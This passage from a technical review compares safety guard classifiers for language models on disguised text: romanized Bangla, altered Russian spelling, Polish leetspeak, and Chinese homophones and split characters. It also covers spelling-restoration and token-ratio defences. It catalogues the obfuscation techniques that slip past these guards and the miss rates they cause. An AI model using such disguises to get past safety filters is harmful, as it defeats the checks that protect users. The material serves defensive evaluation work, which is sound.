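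Hassan and Hossain trained a guard on six written forms of Bangla, and their results give some independent support for training on varied text. On 354 test prompts, the guard detected 88.5% of the unsafe ones, compared with 55.2% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 41.7% for a guard from Nvidia. Its false alarm rate was 20.0%, compared with 13.3% for Qwen3Guard and 35.6% for the Nvidia guard. The comparison is limited because only their guard had trained on similar prompts.

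Including a written form in the training data doesn't always solve the problem. Hassan and Hossain trained their guard on both romanized text and regional dialect. When they put it in front of a small Bangla model, the combined system refused 26.7% of harmless romanized prompts and 60.7% of harmless dialect prompts. The dialect prompts came from a hate-speech dataset, whereas the romanized ones were rewritten versions of standard prompts, so subject matter may explain part of the difference. There were also only 28 harmless dialect prompts.

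### Harmful Russian prompts and their harmless twins

In the Russian study, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) took more care over harmless text. Their guard covers Russian and English and has only 600 million parameters. Where possible, they paired each harmful training example with a harmless one from the same field, so that the guard couldn't simply learn to flag the topic. For example, a harmful prompt about drugs might be paired with a harmless one about pharmacology.

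About 39,000 of the 464,000 training examples had altered spelling, including both harmful and harmless ones. If only harmful training text has odd spelling, a classifier can learn to treat the spelling itself as a sign of harm. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini began to flag harmless Chinese posts after fine-tuning on ten examples.

For the main test, the researchers altered 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests in eight ways. Only some of these are script-based obfuscation, since changing capital letters leaves the spelling intact and an informal rewrite changes the wording. The table gives the guard's results for each alteration and shows the alteration applied to the greeting Привет ("hello"). The first row gives the results for the unaltered requests.

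| Alteration | Example | Used in training | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Привет | Yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | привет | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | ПРИВЕТ | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | пРиВЕт | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Symbols inserted | При\*вет | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols replacing letters | Пр\*вет | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
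| Latin letters | Privet | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Ghbdtn | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewrite | Varies | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

Romanization doubled the misses and more than doubled the false alarms, even though the guard had been trained on romanized text. The informal rewrite caused the most misses, so a change of wording can cause more misses than a change of script.

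The result for the wrong keyboard layout needs careful interpretation. An earlier version of the guard missed 67.5% of these requests. Its training text was converted with one table and the test requests with another, which left the letters б, ж, х, ъ and ю unchanged. The miss rate fell to 12.5% after Oblakov and colleagues changed the training table to match the test table and adjusted the mix of altered examples.

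On a real keyboard, however, those five letters turn into English punctuation, so хлеб ("bread") becomes "[kt," rather than "хktб" as in the test. The improvement may not extend fully to real typing mistakes. The improvement suggests that the guard had learned the conversion narrowly, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

### Fifteen guards compared

Oblakov and colleagues ran 14 other guards on the same Russian requests. F1 scores are a poor way to compare the results because, unlike miss and false alarm rates, they depend on the balance between harmful and harmless requests. The unaltered set has 345 harmful requests and 4,234 harmless ones, while the altered set has 2,756 and 3,599. The higher proportion of harmful requests in the altered set raises the share of flagged requests that are harmful, which raises F1. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B's F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.81 after the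 alterations, though it missed more harmful requests and flagged more harmless ones.

| Guard | Missed, unaltered | Missed, altered | False alarms, unaltered | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
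| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 13% | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B | 26% | 39% | 4% | 7% |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 32% | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 32% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
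| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Twelve guards missed more harmful requests after the alterations. The three Llama Guard versions missed fewer, but they also flagged more harmless requests. Llama Guard 4 flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless altered requests, so its large drop in misses is misleading on its own. Llama Guard 3 had shown the same pattern on romanized Bangla, so these guards seem more likely to flag unfamiliar text whether or not it is harmful.

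The rise in false alarms is smaller than it appears in the table, because the two sets contain different harmless requests. Most of those in the unaltered set are ordinary messages, while those in the altered set are all rewritten twins on sensitive topics. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of all the unaltered harmless requests, but 5.3% of the unaltered twins. It flagged about 14% of the twins after alteration, so the spelling accounts for a rise from about 5%, not 2%. The miss rates don't have this problem, since the altered harmful requests all derive from the same 345 originals.

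HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the lowest miss rate in both sets, but Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B came close on altered text and raised far fewer false alarms. If 10,000 altered requests arrived and 100 were harmful, HiveTraceGuard-Pro would catch about 87 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag nearly 1,300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B would catch about 85 and wrongly flag about 500. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the smaller model, was faster, typically taking 14 milliseconds per request in the researchers' benchmark, compared with 153 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

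### A trade-off that retraining did not remove

For any guard that flags texts that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but causes more false alarms. Better training should reduce both missed harm and false alarms by helping the guard separate harmful from harmless text, but Oblakov and colleagues could not achieve this for altered text.

An earlier version of their guard missed 6.1% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but it flagged 35.8% of harmless ones. The released version misses 12.5% and flags 26.2%. The researchers then tried six more rounds of added training data, and whenever one error rate on altered text improved, the other got worse. One round, aimed at reducing unnecessary refusals, lowered false alarms for the wrong layout to 22.2%, but misses across altered requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the researchers didn't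 adopt it.

All these attempts used a model of the same size, so they can't show whether the limit lies in the data or in the model. The comparison of guards suggests that more capacity probably helps. On altered text, the two larger Qwen3Guard versions made fewer errors of both kinds than the smallest one, and the same was true of the larger YuFeng guard compared with the smaller one.

Larger models are not always more accurate on such text, though. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a 32-billion-parameter model to label training examples for their guard. On a set of test items, it flagged 82.7% of the harmless texts typed in the wrong keyboard layout, while their own small model flagged 25.3%.

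The Russian results also depend heavily on unpublished tests that the developers wrote themselves. They used the main test during development to decide which versions to keep, so the released guard's scores on it may be too favourable. The guard ranked third of 35 across all 19 groups of benchmarks, but fifth when they left out the three groups built from their own data. Its 99.9% detection rate on another Russian test, which covers attempts to override a system's instructions, is weak evidence because at least 27.1% of that test overlapped with the training data.

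The researchers did reserve one small test until the guard was finished. The guard missed only 9.0% of its 156 harmful requests, but flagged 40 of its 71 harmless chatbot replies (56%), compared with 4.3% of harmless replies in the main test. These 71 replies were in standard spelling and most came from role-play, so the result is weak evidence about altered text. It does show how much the false alarm rate can change when the harmless text comes from a new source.

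### What carries over and what needs training

Content classifiers can recognise harm fairly well in languages they were not trained on. Bramhecha and colleagues tested IndicGuard on six languages left out of its training. Its F1 for prompts ranged from 75 in Konkani to 84 in Nepali, compared with an average of 88 in its training languages. But its misses doubled when Bangla, one of its training languages, was romanized.

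The guard had an advantage on the six new languages that it lacked on romanized Bangla, because it had trained on similar characters and many related words. Five of the languages are normally written in Devanagari, which Hindi and Marathi also use, and Assamese uses nearly the same script as Bangla. The test prompts were also machine translations, like the training text.

PolyGuard did almost as well as IndicGuard in Bangla script, even though, according to Kabir and colleagues, PolyGuard's training didn't include Bangla. A shared script therefore can't be the whole explanation. The general model underlying PolyGuard had presumably been trained on plenty of Bangla script and much less romanized Bangla. The most plausible explanation is that safety training carries over to written forms that the underlying model already handles well. Gemma 4's steady results on romanized prompts also fit this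 explanation.

A guard needs training examples of any form that its underlying model reads badly, and the examples have to resemble what people actually write. Romanized training prompts more than doubled the BanglaShield classifier's score on romanized text. In an early version of the Russian guard, leaving out wrong-layout examples raised the miss rate on wrong-layout text from 35.7% to 62.6%. The examples should include harmless text in the same form, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether the guard has learned to read the spelling or to treat it as a sign of harm.

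A model can read disguised text correctly and still misjudge it. In their test of disguised Chinese, Wang and colleagues had models write out the text as they saw it and the message they thought it contained, then judge it. Depending on how strictly the researchers compared the texts, the first error occurred in reading in 17% to 34% of responses, in recovering the message in 10% to 15%, and in the final judgment in 27% to 39%. Many of the judgment errors probably had nothing to do with the disguise, since the models agreed with the reference labels on only about 65% of the original posts.

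Romanization also removes some information that no guard can recover with certainty, such as the difference between Bangla letters that writers all spell "s". *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) reports that converting romanized Bangla back to native script recovered almost none of the performance that models had lost, and concludes that romanization had destroyed the information. The BanglaShield results suggest a smaller loss, since a classifier trained on all three forms scored 84.4 on romanized text and 87.8 on Bangla script. The conversion in *5-Dialects-BN* followed fixed rules and got between 14% and 21% of characters wrong, which may explain much of its failure. Other kinds of respelling are easier to reverse. *Baszta* (2026) reports that restoring the spelling before classification recovered most of the accuracy that a Polish safety classifier had lost on altered text.

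## Defences that restore the original spelling

Developers can put a program that restores standard spelling in front of an existing guard without retraining the guard, and the simpler cleaning steps take almost no computing time. If the program could undo every disguise, a guard trained only on standard spelling would be enough. But working out what the writer meant is difficult, and when the program changes an ordinary word by mistake, the guard checks the altered text instead of the original.

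### The steps in order

A full cleaning program has six steps, and the early ones need the least guesswork. The first is Unicode normalization, which can use the form NFC or NFKC. If a file stores Å as a plain A followed by a separate ring, NFC combines the two into one character. NFKC does the same and also replaces decorative variants with ordinary characters. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating transcription programs, gives the example of 𝔗, a T in old German type, which NFC leaves unchanged and NFKC turns into an ordinary T. NFKC also turns the wide letters ａｐｐｌｅ, a style found in Japanese text, into "apple". It occasionally changes the meaning, as when "1½ cups" becomes "11⁄2 cups".

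The program then removes invisible characters, such as a zero-width space in the middle of "apple". It should normalize the text again afterwards, because an invisible character between a letter and its accent prevents NFC from joining them. Some invisible characters have a legitimate use. Persian writers put one inside می‌خواهم ("I want") to keep two letters from connecting, and others join emoji of separate people into a single family emoji.

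Folding uses a table to replace look-alike letters with the letters they imitate. Normalization can't do this, because Unicode treats the Cyrillic а and the Latin a as different letters. When Creanga and Dinu applied NFKC to texts with look-alikes, their detector of AI-written text still missed 41% of them, the same share as without NFKC. A table of common look-alikes lowered the share to 2%.

Leetspeak reversal turns "4pple" into "apple". It requires some guessing, since the 1 stands for an i in "h1ll" and for an l in "he1p". It has to run after NFKC normalization, which converts the full-width digit ４ to an ordinary 4.

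The last two steps depend on the language. Back-transliteration converts romanized words to native script, so "seb" becomes the Hindi सेब ("apple"). For Chinese, the program has to recover the intended characters from context, for example by changing 平果 back to 苹果 ("apple").

A fixed rule can undo a disguise reliably only if each disguised form has one possible original. Many disguises discard information, so several originals can produce the same disguised form, and a program has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

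| Disguise | Example | Step that undoes it | Is a fixed rule enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent stored separately | A and a ring for Å | NFC | Yes |
| Wide or decorative letters | ａｐｐｌｅ | NFKC | Yes, with rare damage to fractions and the like |
| Invisible characters | "apple" with a zero-width space inside | Removal | Mostly, but some languages need a few of them |
| Look-alike letters | "аpple" with a Cyrillic а | Folding | Only if the program knows which script the writer intended |
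| Leetspeak | 4pple | Leetspeak reversal | Only for light forms, in languages that don't use digits as letters |
| Missing accents | Polish "zadanie" ("task") for "żądanie" ("demand") | Recovery from context | No |
| Missing Arabic dots | ٮحار for "carpenter" or "seas" | Recovery from context | No |
| Romanized words | Hindi "kam" for "less" or "work" | Back-transliteration | No |
| Chinese homophones and similar characters | 平果 for 苹果 | Recovery from context | No |
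| Split Chinese characters | 女子 for 好 | Recovery from context | No |
| Pinyin initials | "sr" for "birthday", "income" and others | Recovery from context | No |

### Ordinary words that cleaning damages

All three letters of the Russian word сор ("litter") have Latin look-alikes, so a program that replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin ones turns it into "cop". If a student of Russian asks a chatbot what сор means and the program processes the question first, the chatbot receives a question about the word "cop" instead.

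Replacing look-alike letters only in words that mix scripts protects all-Cyrillic words such as the Russian сор ("litter"), but it also misses any English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. It can still corrupt legitimate mixtures such as "SIM-карта" ("SIM card"). If the program treats the hyphenated term as one word, it replaces the Cyrillic а and р in карта with Latin letters, leaving карта itself in a mix of scripts.

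The direction of folding also matters. If someone replaces the Cyrillic o's in the Russian word молоко ("milk") with Latin o's, a table that only converts letters to Latin leaves them unchanged. The program has to recognise that the word is Russian and change the o's back to Cyrillic.

Reversing leetspeak corrupts Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. It turns "3asal" ("honey") into "easal", which is neither Arabic nor English. Programs often protect numbers by leaving strings of digits alone, but that doesn't help when the digit is part of a word. Checking the script doesn't help either, since English also uses Latin letters. The program would have to identify the language first, which is hard in a message of two or three words. Reversal also corrupts some English terms, such as "mp3", which becomes "mpe".

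Some cleaning programs also strip accents. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes all combining marks, the separate signs that Unicode can attach to a letter. Its texts are all in English, where this rarely matters. In Russian, the same step would turn мой ("my") into мои, the plural form, because Unicode can store й as и plus a mark. In Japanese, it would turn かぎ ("key") into かき ("persimmon").

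Developers can limit the damage by giving the cleaned text only to the guard and the original message to the model. The student would then get an answer about the Russian word, unless the guard blocked the altered question.

### A small table against the full Unicode list

A longer table of look-alike characters catches more disguises but also changes more ordinary text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) measured both effects with nine detectors of AI-written text. They used RAID and DetectRL, two collections of English texts by humans and AI, in normal and altered versions. One cleaning program used a table of 47 look-alikes, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek. Another used the 1,861 entries in Unicode's list of confusable characters that map to an unaccented Latin letter, a digit or a common symbol.

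| | Small table | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes changed back, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Look-alikes changed back, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered documents changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more normal human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

On RAID, the two programs restored detection of the altered texts about equally well. With the small table, the detectors caught 86% to 104% as many texts as they did when the texts were unaltered, and with the full list they caught 80% to 105% as many. The full list caused more false alarms and had no clear benefit. Part of the problem is that it treats some distinct letters as equivalent, so it changes a look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l.

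The small table had an advantage on RAID, though, because Shill and Nandi had chosen its entries to cover the look-alikes used there. It lacked only one, a Cyrillic version of the capital I. On DetectRL, which uses other look-alikes, it missed more than a third of them. A developer who doesn't know which characters people will use can't expect the table to work as well as it did on RAID. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) found that cleaning rules written without seeing the test removed only about a third of the errors caused by unfamiliar Unicode changes, while rules written with the list of changes in mind removed nearly all of them.

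Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts, which most earlier tests had left untouched. They set each detector to flag 1% of normal human documents. When they inserted zero-width spaces, one detector flagged 98.5% of the human documents, and removing the spaces brought the rate back to 1.0%. People can pick up invisible characters by copying text from a web page, so removing them protects innocent writers as well as helping to detect disguised text. Cleaning can't undo changes of wording. It restored none of the original words after a program had replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms.

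### Six alterations of Polish prompts

The best test of text cleaning on a harm classifier used *Baszta*, a small Polish model that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its developers wrote a program that replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alike letters with Latin ones, removes spaces between letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and reverses leetspeak. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without cleaning.

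On the unaltered prompts, the classifier's macro F1 was 0.496. In the table, "Changed predictions" is the share of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions that differed from its decisions on the unaltered prompts.

| Alteration | Macro F1, not cleaned | Macro F1, cleaned | Changed predictions, not cleaned | Changed predictions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
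| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The alterations lowered macro F1 by 9.1 points on average, and cleaning recovered 6.9 of them (the averages in the table are rounded). Of the 2,600 decisions, five for each of the 520 prompts, about 226 changed without cleaning and about 78 with it. Folding reversed the look-alikes completely. Cleaning worked least well on combined alterations, which is a concern because a writer can use several at once.

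The program is designed not to restore missing accents. Many Poles leave them out when typing quickly, the classifier already works well without them, and restoring them would require guessing between words such as "zadanie" and "żądanie".

The developers describe the test as a "partly closed loop" because their program reversed alterations that they had made themselves. The classifier's training data also included look-alikes, leetspeak and missing accents. Someone trying to get past the filter could choose a substitution that the program doesn't cover.

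The test also doesn't measure how often cleaning turns a harmless message into one the classifier flags, because all 520 prompts are harmful. Running the same program on a large sample of everyday Polish messages, with their product codes, nicknames and foreign words, would be a simple way to find out.

### Cleaning new text but not the training data

Mady and colleagues found that it can be a mistake to clean a classifier's training data in the same way as the text it later receives. They trained versions of an AI-text detector on data that included altered documents from RAID, with and without cleaning the data first. They then tested each version on new documents, with and without cleaning those. The table shows how many of the AI-written texts the detector caught in each combination when it was set to flag 1% of human-written texts.

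| Training data | New text | AI-written texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 93.8% |
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% |

Cleaning the training data removed the examples that would have taught the detector to handle altered text. After the program restored the look-alike characters and deleted the invisible ones, many altered documents were identical to their originals, and the researchers' software discarded the duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 RAID documents, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%.

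The obfuscation severely reduced detection only when new text was left uncleaned. In that case, the detector trained on cleaned data caught 11.05% of the texts with look-alike characters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on uncleaned data raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%, and cleaning the new text as well raised both to 96.98%.

If developers always clean new text, the evidence against cleaning the training data is weaker. The difference in the table is only two points, and results varied by more than ten points across three training runs of one set-up that differed only in their random starting point. In a second set of models, which also used handcrafted measurements of style, the difference was seven points. Leaving altered examples in the training data is still the safer choice, because they help the classifier with any disguise that the cleaning program misses.

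In this study, cleaning left the detector's results unchanged to four decimal places on two other English collections without altered characters. Mady and colleagues didn't test other scripts, where folding and accent removal would damage the text much more.

### Returning romanized text to native script

A back-transliteration program has to choose an original spelling for each word. The romanised Hindi message "mujhe kam do" can mean "give me less" (मुझे कम दो) or "give me work" (मुझे काम दो), both natural sentences. The program also has to identify "do" as Hindi here while leaving English words unchanged. If it chooses wrongly, the guard receives a fluent sentence with a different meaning and no sign that the conversion was uncertain.

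Whether converting text back to its original script helps seems to depend on the quality of the conversion. In the Indian medical messages, returning romanized text to native script improved GPT-4o's labels. A rule-based conversion of Bangla dialects, which got many characters wrong, barely helped. Tests of back-transliteration applied before text reaches a guard model are hard to find. Kabir and colleagues avoided the conversion by training their Bangla classifier on all the written forms, so their results don't show whether converting the text back would have worked as well.

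### Recovering Chinese words from context

The most thorough attempt to restore disguised Chinese is C2TU, the tool by Ma and colleagues that links characters by sound. It relies on a list of insulting words and on a language model that judges which version of a sentence is more natural. The researchers didn't train the model further or give it written instructions. The method works as follows:

1. Build a homophone graph, a network in which each character is a point and a line connects any two that can sound alike.
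2. Prepare a toxic lexicon, a list of insulting words in their original spelling. Ma and colleagues removed popular disguised spellings from it.
3. Compare every short stretch of the text with every word of the same length in the lexicon. If the graph connects each character with its counterpart, the stretch is a candidate.
4. For each candidate, calculate how probable the language model finds the sentence with the original characters and with the word from the lexicon.
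5. Make the replacement that improves the sentence most. Then recalculate the other candidates, since the context has changed, and repeat until no replacement makes the sentence more probable.

The decision in step 4 uses the difference

d = log P(sentence as written) − log P(sentence with the replacement)

If d is negative, the replacement makes the sentence more probable. As a harmless example, suppose the lexicon contains 苹果 ("apple"). In 我吃了一个平果 ("I ate a 平果"), the method finds 平果 as a candidate. If the model gives the sentence a log probability of −42 as written and −35 with 苹果, then d is −7. The corrected sentence is about 1,100 times as probable, so the program makes the change. In 他的水平果然很高 ("his level really is high"), the characters 平果 also match, but replacing them would break up two ordinary words and make the sentence much less probable, so the program would leave the text alone.

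Most language models predict each word only from the words before it, so they can't directly give the probability of a word given the text on both sides. Comparing whole sentences solves this problem. The probability of the word equals the probability of the whole sentence divided by that of the surrounding text, which is the same for both versions of the sentence and so cancels out. Ma and colleagues also built a version with BERT, an older type of model that can use the words on both sides. This version hides one character at a time and predicts it from the rest.

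They tested the methods on the homophone posts from *ToxiCloakCN* and on 10,415 posts from COLDataset, another Chinese collection, in which they had themselves replaced words with homophones. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for restoring whole posts. A disguised post counts as correct only if the program restores every disguised character and changes nothing else.

| Method | *ToxiCloakCN* | COLDataset |
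|---|---|---|
| Replace every match, without using context | 2.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with instructions | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Simple-CSC, a general spelling corrector | 41.3 | 57.4 |
| C2TU with BERT | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| C2TU with Baichuan2-7B | 70.0 | 88.5 |

Context made the biggest difference on *ToxiCloakCN*. When the program replaced every match, fewer than one in ten of its changes were right. When it used context, about nine in ten were right, but the share of disguised characters it restored fell from 78% to 64%. Replacing every match worked much better on COLDataset, probably because the lexicon there had only 115 words, compared with 387 for *ToxiCloakCN*.

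The test was easier than real moderation because C2TU's lexicon contained nearly every word it needed. For COLDataset, Ma and colleagues used the same 115 words to create the disguises and to find them. For *ToxiCloakCN*, whose disguises came from an existing list of insults, they used a corrected version of that list as the lexicon. On a real platform, people invent new insults, and C2TU can't restore a word that isn't in its lexicon.

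It also can't restore split characters, because it only compares strings of equal length, and 木又寸 is longer than 树 ("tree"). It can handle similar-looking characters if a graph of shapes replaces the graph of sounds. In a smaller test on such characters, it scored 94.9 for restoring whole posts, compared with 67.9 for Simple-CSC.

Some errors come from characters with more than one reading. One post contained 女生 ("girl", nǚshēng) disguised as 女省. The character 省 can be read as shěng or xǐng, and C2TU restored the word as 女性 ("woman", nǚxìng). A strict comparison counts this as wrong, though the post still makes sense. Three people checked 200 restored posts and found no remaining disguise in 89% of them.

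Ma and colleagues measured how well the method restores spelling, but didn't run a harm classifier on the restored text. They recommend that a person check every post it flags. They also say they won't let governments or companies closely tied to governments use it, because a tool that restores disguised insults could just as easily restore disguised political criticism.

### Decoding by a language model

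Asking a general language model to restore the text would avoid the need for separate rules for every disguise. Ma and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, instructing them to correct disguised characters, keep the sentence the same length and return nothing else. Both did worse than a dedicated spelling corrector, as the table shows.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 appear to have changed far too much of the text in *ToxiCloakCN*. Only about 2.6% of the characters needed correcting, so leaving the text unchanged would have got 97.4% of characters right. GPT-4o got 86.6% right and DeepSeek-V3 82.6%. Some of these errors may come from the scoring, since one added or missing character can shift the rest of the sentence out of line with the reference. The models may also have reworded informal sentences that were already correct.

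Results for Korean are similar. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied spellings that Koreans use in online reviews, such as 헌쿡인 열어분 for 한국인 여러분 ("fellow Koreans"). They altered each sentence in two to four ways, based on sound, shape, script, word structure or added symbols, and asked models to restore the original spelling of the harmless sentences. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how closely the short sequences of characters in an answer match those in the original.

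GPT-4.1 had a chrF score of 41.8 without examples and 52.6 with five examples in the prompt. Three native speakers averaged 82.1 on 500 of the sentences. Three smaller open models scored between 8 and 15 without examples. Further training on obfuscated text raised their scores to 34 to 40, but they scored only 22 to 31 on 144 real reviews. A low chrF doesn't always mean that a model misunderstood, because a correct paraphrase also loses points. But on a second measure, which compares meaning, GPT-4.1 with examples still scored lower than the native speakers, at 87.2 compared with 95.6. The sentences were also harder than text with a single disguise, because Lee and colleagues sometimes shuffled syllables as well as respelling them.

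All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which probably restore spelling better. Comparable tests of the newest models are hard to find.

Moderation may not require perfect restoration. GPT-4o-mini detected far more disguised Chinese insults when Yang and colleagues told it to restore the spelling first, even though it often recovered the wrong words. But the same model restored and judged the text in that test. A separate guard would receive only the restored sentence, so if the first model had wrongly turned a harmless sentence into an insult, the guard would be judging the insult.

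## Defences that work on the text as written

Some defences work without restoring the standard spelling. They may flag text that looks unusual, use a model that has information about how characters sound and look, or check something other than the prompt, such as the answer.

### Counting characters per token

The filter that Zychlinski and Kainan propose in *Broken-Token* needs the least computation of these defences. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Common words become long tokens and ciphers break into short ones, so a low average suggests that the text is obfuscated. A chat system has to tokenize every prompt anyway, so the division adds almost no computation.

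For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter flags any text with fewer than 2.92 characters per token. The table shows this threshold applied to the earlier English passage, the same passage with its letters shifted, and a romanized Hindi sentence meaning "I need water". The two token counts for the Hindi sentence are hypothetical.

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
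| English passage | 613 | 128 | 4.79 | No |
| Same passage, letters shifted | 613 | 294 | 2.09 | Yes |
| "mujhe paani chahiye", if it takes six tokens | 19 | 6 | 3.17 | No |
| "mujhe paani chahiye", if it takes seven tokens | 19 | 7 | 2.71 | Yes |

Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each: leetspeak, shifted letters, reversed text, Base64 and binary code. With a separate threshold for each of four tokenizers, the filter distinguished leetspeak from normal text with an accuracy of 99.4% to 99.8%. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts, which would make these figures slightly too high. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the accuracy was 99.6% for four very different types of alteration. Only the normal prompts were the same in all four comparisons, so most of the errors were probably normal prompts that the filter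 flagged by mistake, about 0.8% of all normal prompts.

The leetspeak in this test replaced nine letters wherever they occurred, but changing one letter of one sensitive word hardly affects the average for a long prompt. To find short disguised passages, the researchers suggest calculating the average for every run of five tokens. They give one example and no false alarm rate. Ordinary prompts contain surnames, product codes and web addresses, so this version would probably flag many more of them than the whole-prompt average does.

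The filter works poorly for Chinese and Arabic. Chinese words are usually one or two characters long, so even a token that contains a whole word falls below the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks non-Latin characters into pieces. It splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens, each of which produces at least one character when decoded separately. The decoded text is therefore at least twice as long as the original, while text in Latin letters stays the same length. A developer can use the ratio of the decoded length to the original length to exempt text in non-Latin scripts from the threshold.

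The exemption protects people who write in Chinese or Arabic, but it also lets through text disguised with Chinese homophones, split characters or undotted Arabic. The researchers do not address disguises in these scripts because they see no firm evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

Romanized text is written in Latin letters, so it gets no exemption. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test any, so the false alarm rate for it is unknown. For a message as short as the Hindi sentence above, a single token can change the result, which may therefore differ between tokenizers. Arabizi may be at greater risk of false alarms because it mixes digits with letters, and tokenizers generally separate the two. Measuring the false alarm rate would take only a tokenizer and a collection of real, harmless messages.

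Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm. A developer could reduce the damage by sending flagged prompts to a stronger guard instead of blocking them. Zychlinski and Kainan also suggest using the filter to clean training data. That could hurt people who write in Latin letters even more, because a model trained without their spelling would handle it less well.

### Adding sound and shape

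Language models normally have to learn from context that 苹 and 平 sound alike. Before chatbots became common, researchers tried to build this information into encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers (vectors) for tasks such as classification. ChineseBERT, from 2021, combines three vectors for each character, one that identifies the character, one from images of it in several fonts, and one from its pinyin. When 苹果 ("apple") is written as 平果, the pinyin vector of the first character is still correct. When 池塘 ("pond") is written as 也塘, the image vector of 也 resembles that of 池.

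RoCBert, from 2022, also uses sound and shape. Its training rewarded similar vectors for a sentence and a deliberately altered version of it, and different vectors for unrelated sentences. The sound and shape vectors are less useful for split characters, because 木又寸 (树 split into its parts) enters the model as three characters, each with its own sound and shape.

Later work on this idea includes a 2025 method by Wu and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, that improves the detection of offensive Chinese by modelling the links between spelling, sound and meaning. But these systems are classifiers, and adding such vectors to a large chat model would mean changing its inputs and training it further. Two simpler methods work with existing models.

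One defence is to put a pinyin transcription next to the original text. Guo and colleagues found that this helped Qwen2.5-32B as well as GPT-4o. Out of 250 offensive comments, Qwen missed 105 instead of 119, while its false alarms rose from 37 to 39. This brought it close to two models that reason before answering, o3-mini (114 misses) and QwQ-32B (107). All three still missed more than 40% of the offensive comments.

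The other method is to show the model a picture of the text. Wang and colleagues tested this with split characters and with characters rebuilt from the symbols of other scripts, such as カロ for 加. With text input, models kept 83.6% of their correct decisions for split characters and 76.2% for rebuilt ones. With images, they kept 78.1% and 80.7%. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because two of the 12 models can't process images, but matching cases showed a similar pattern. A picture preserves the resemblance between カロ and 加, which the code points don't show. This is less useful for split characters, because the model still has to join the parts. Reading text from an image can also introduce new errors.

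### Harmless counterparts for each disguise

In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) try to keep their guard from relying on surface features such as odd spelling. The guard is for AI agents, models that can run code, browse the web and use other tools. The paper lists 185 kinds of threat, including several disguises, and gives a risky and a harmless example of each. For pinyin, the risky example asks for help cracking a password, and the harmless one asks for pronunciation practice with "ni hao ma" ("how are you?"). For random characters inserted into words, the harmless example is a question about an order number that mixes letters and digits.

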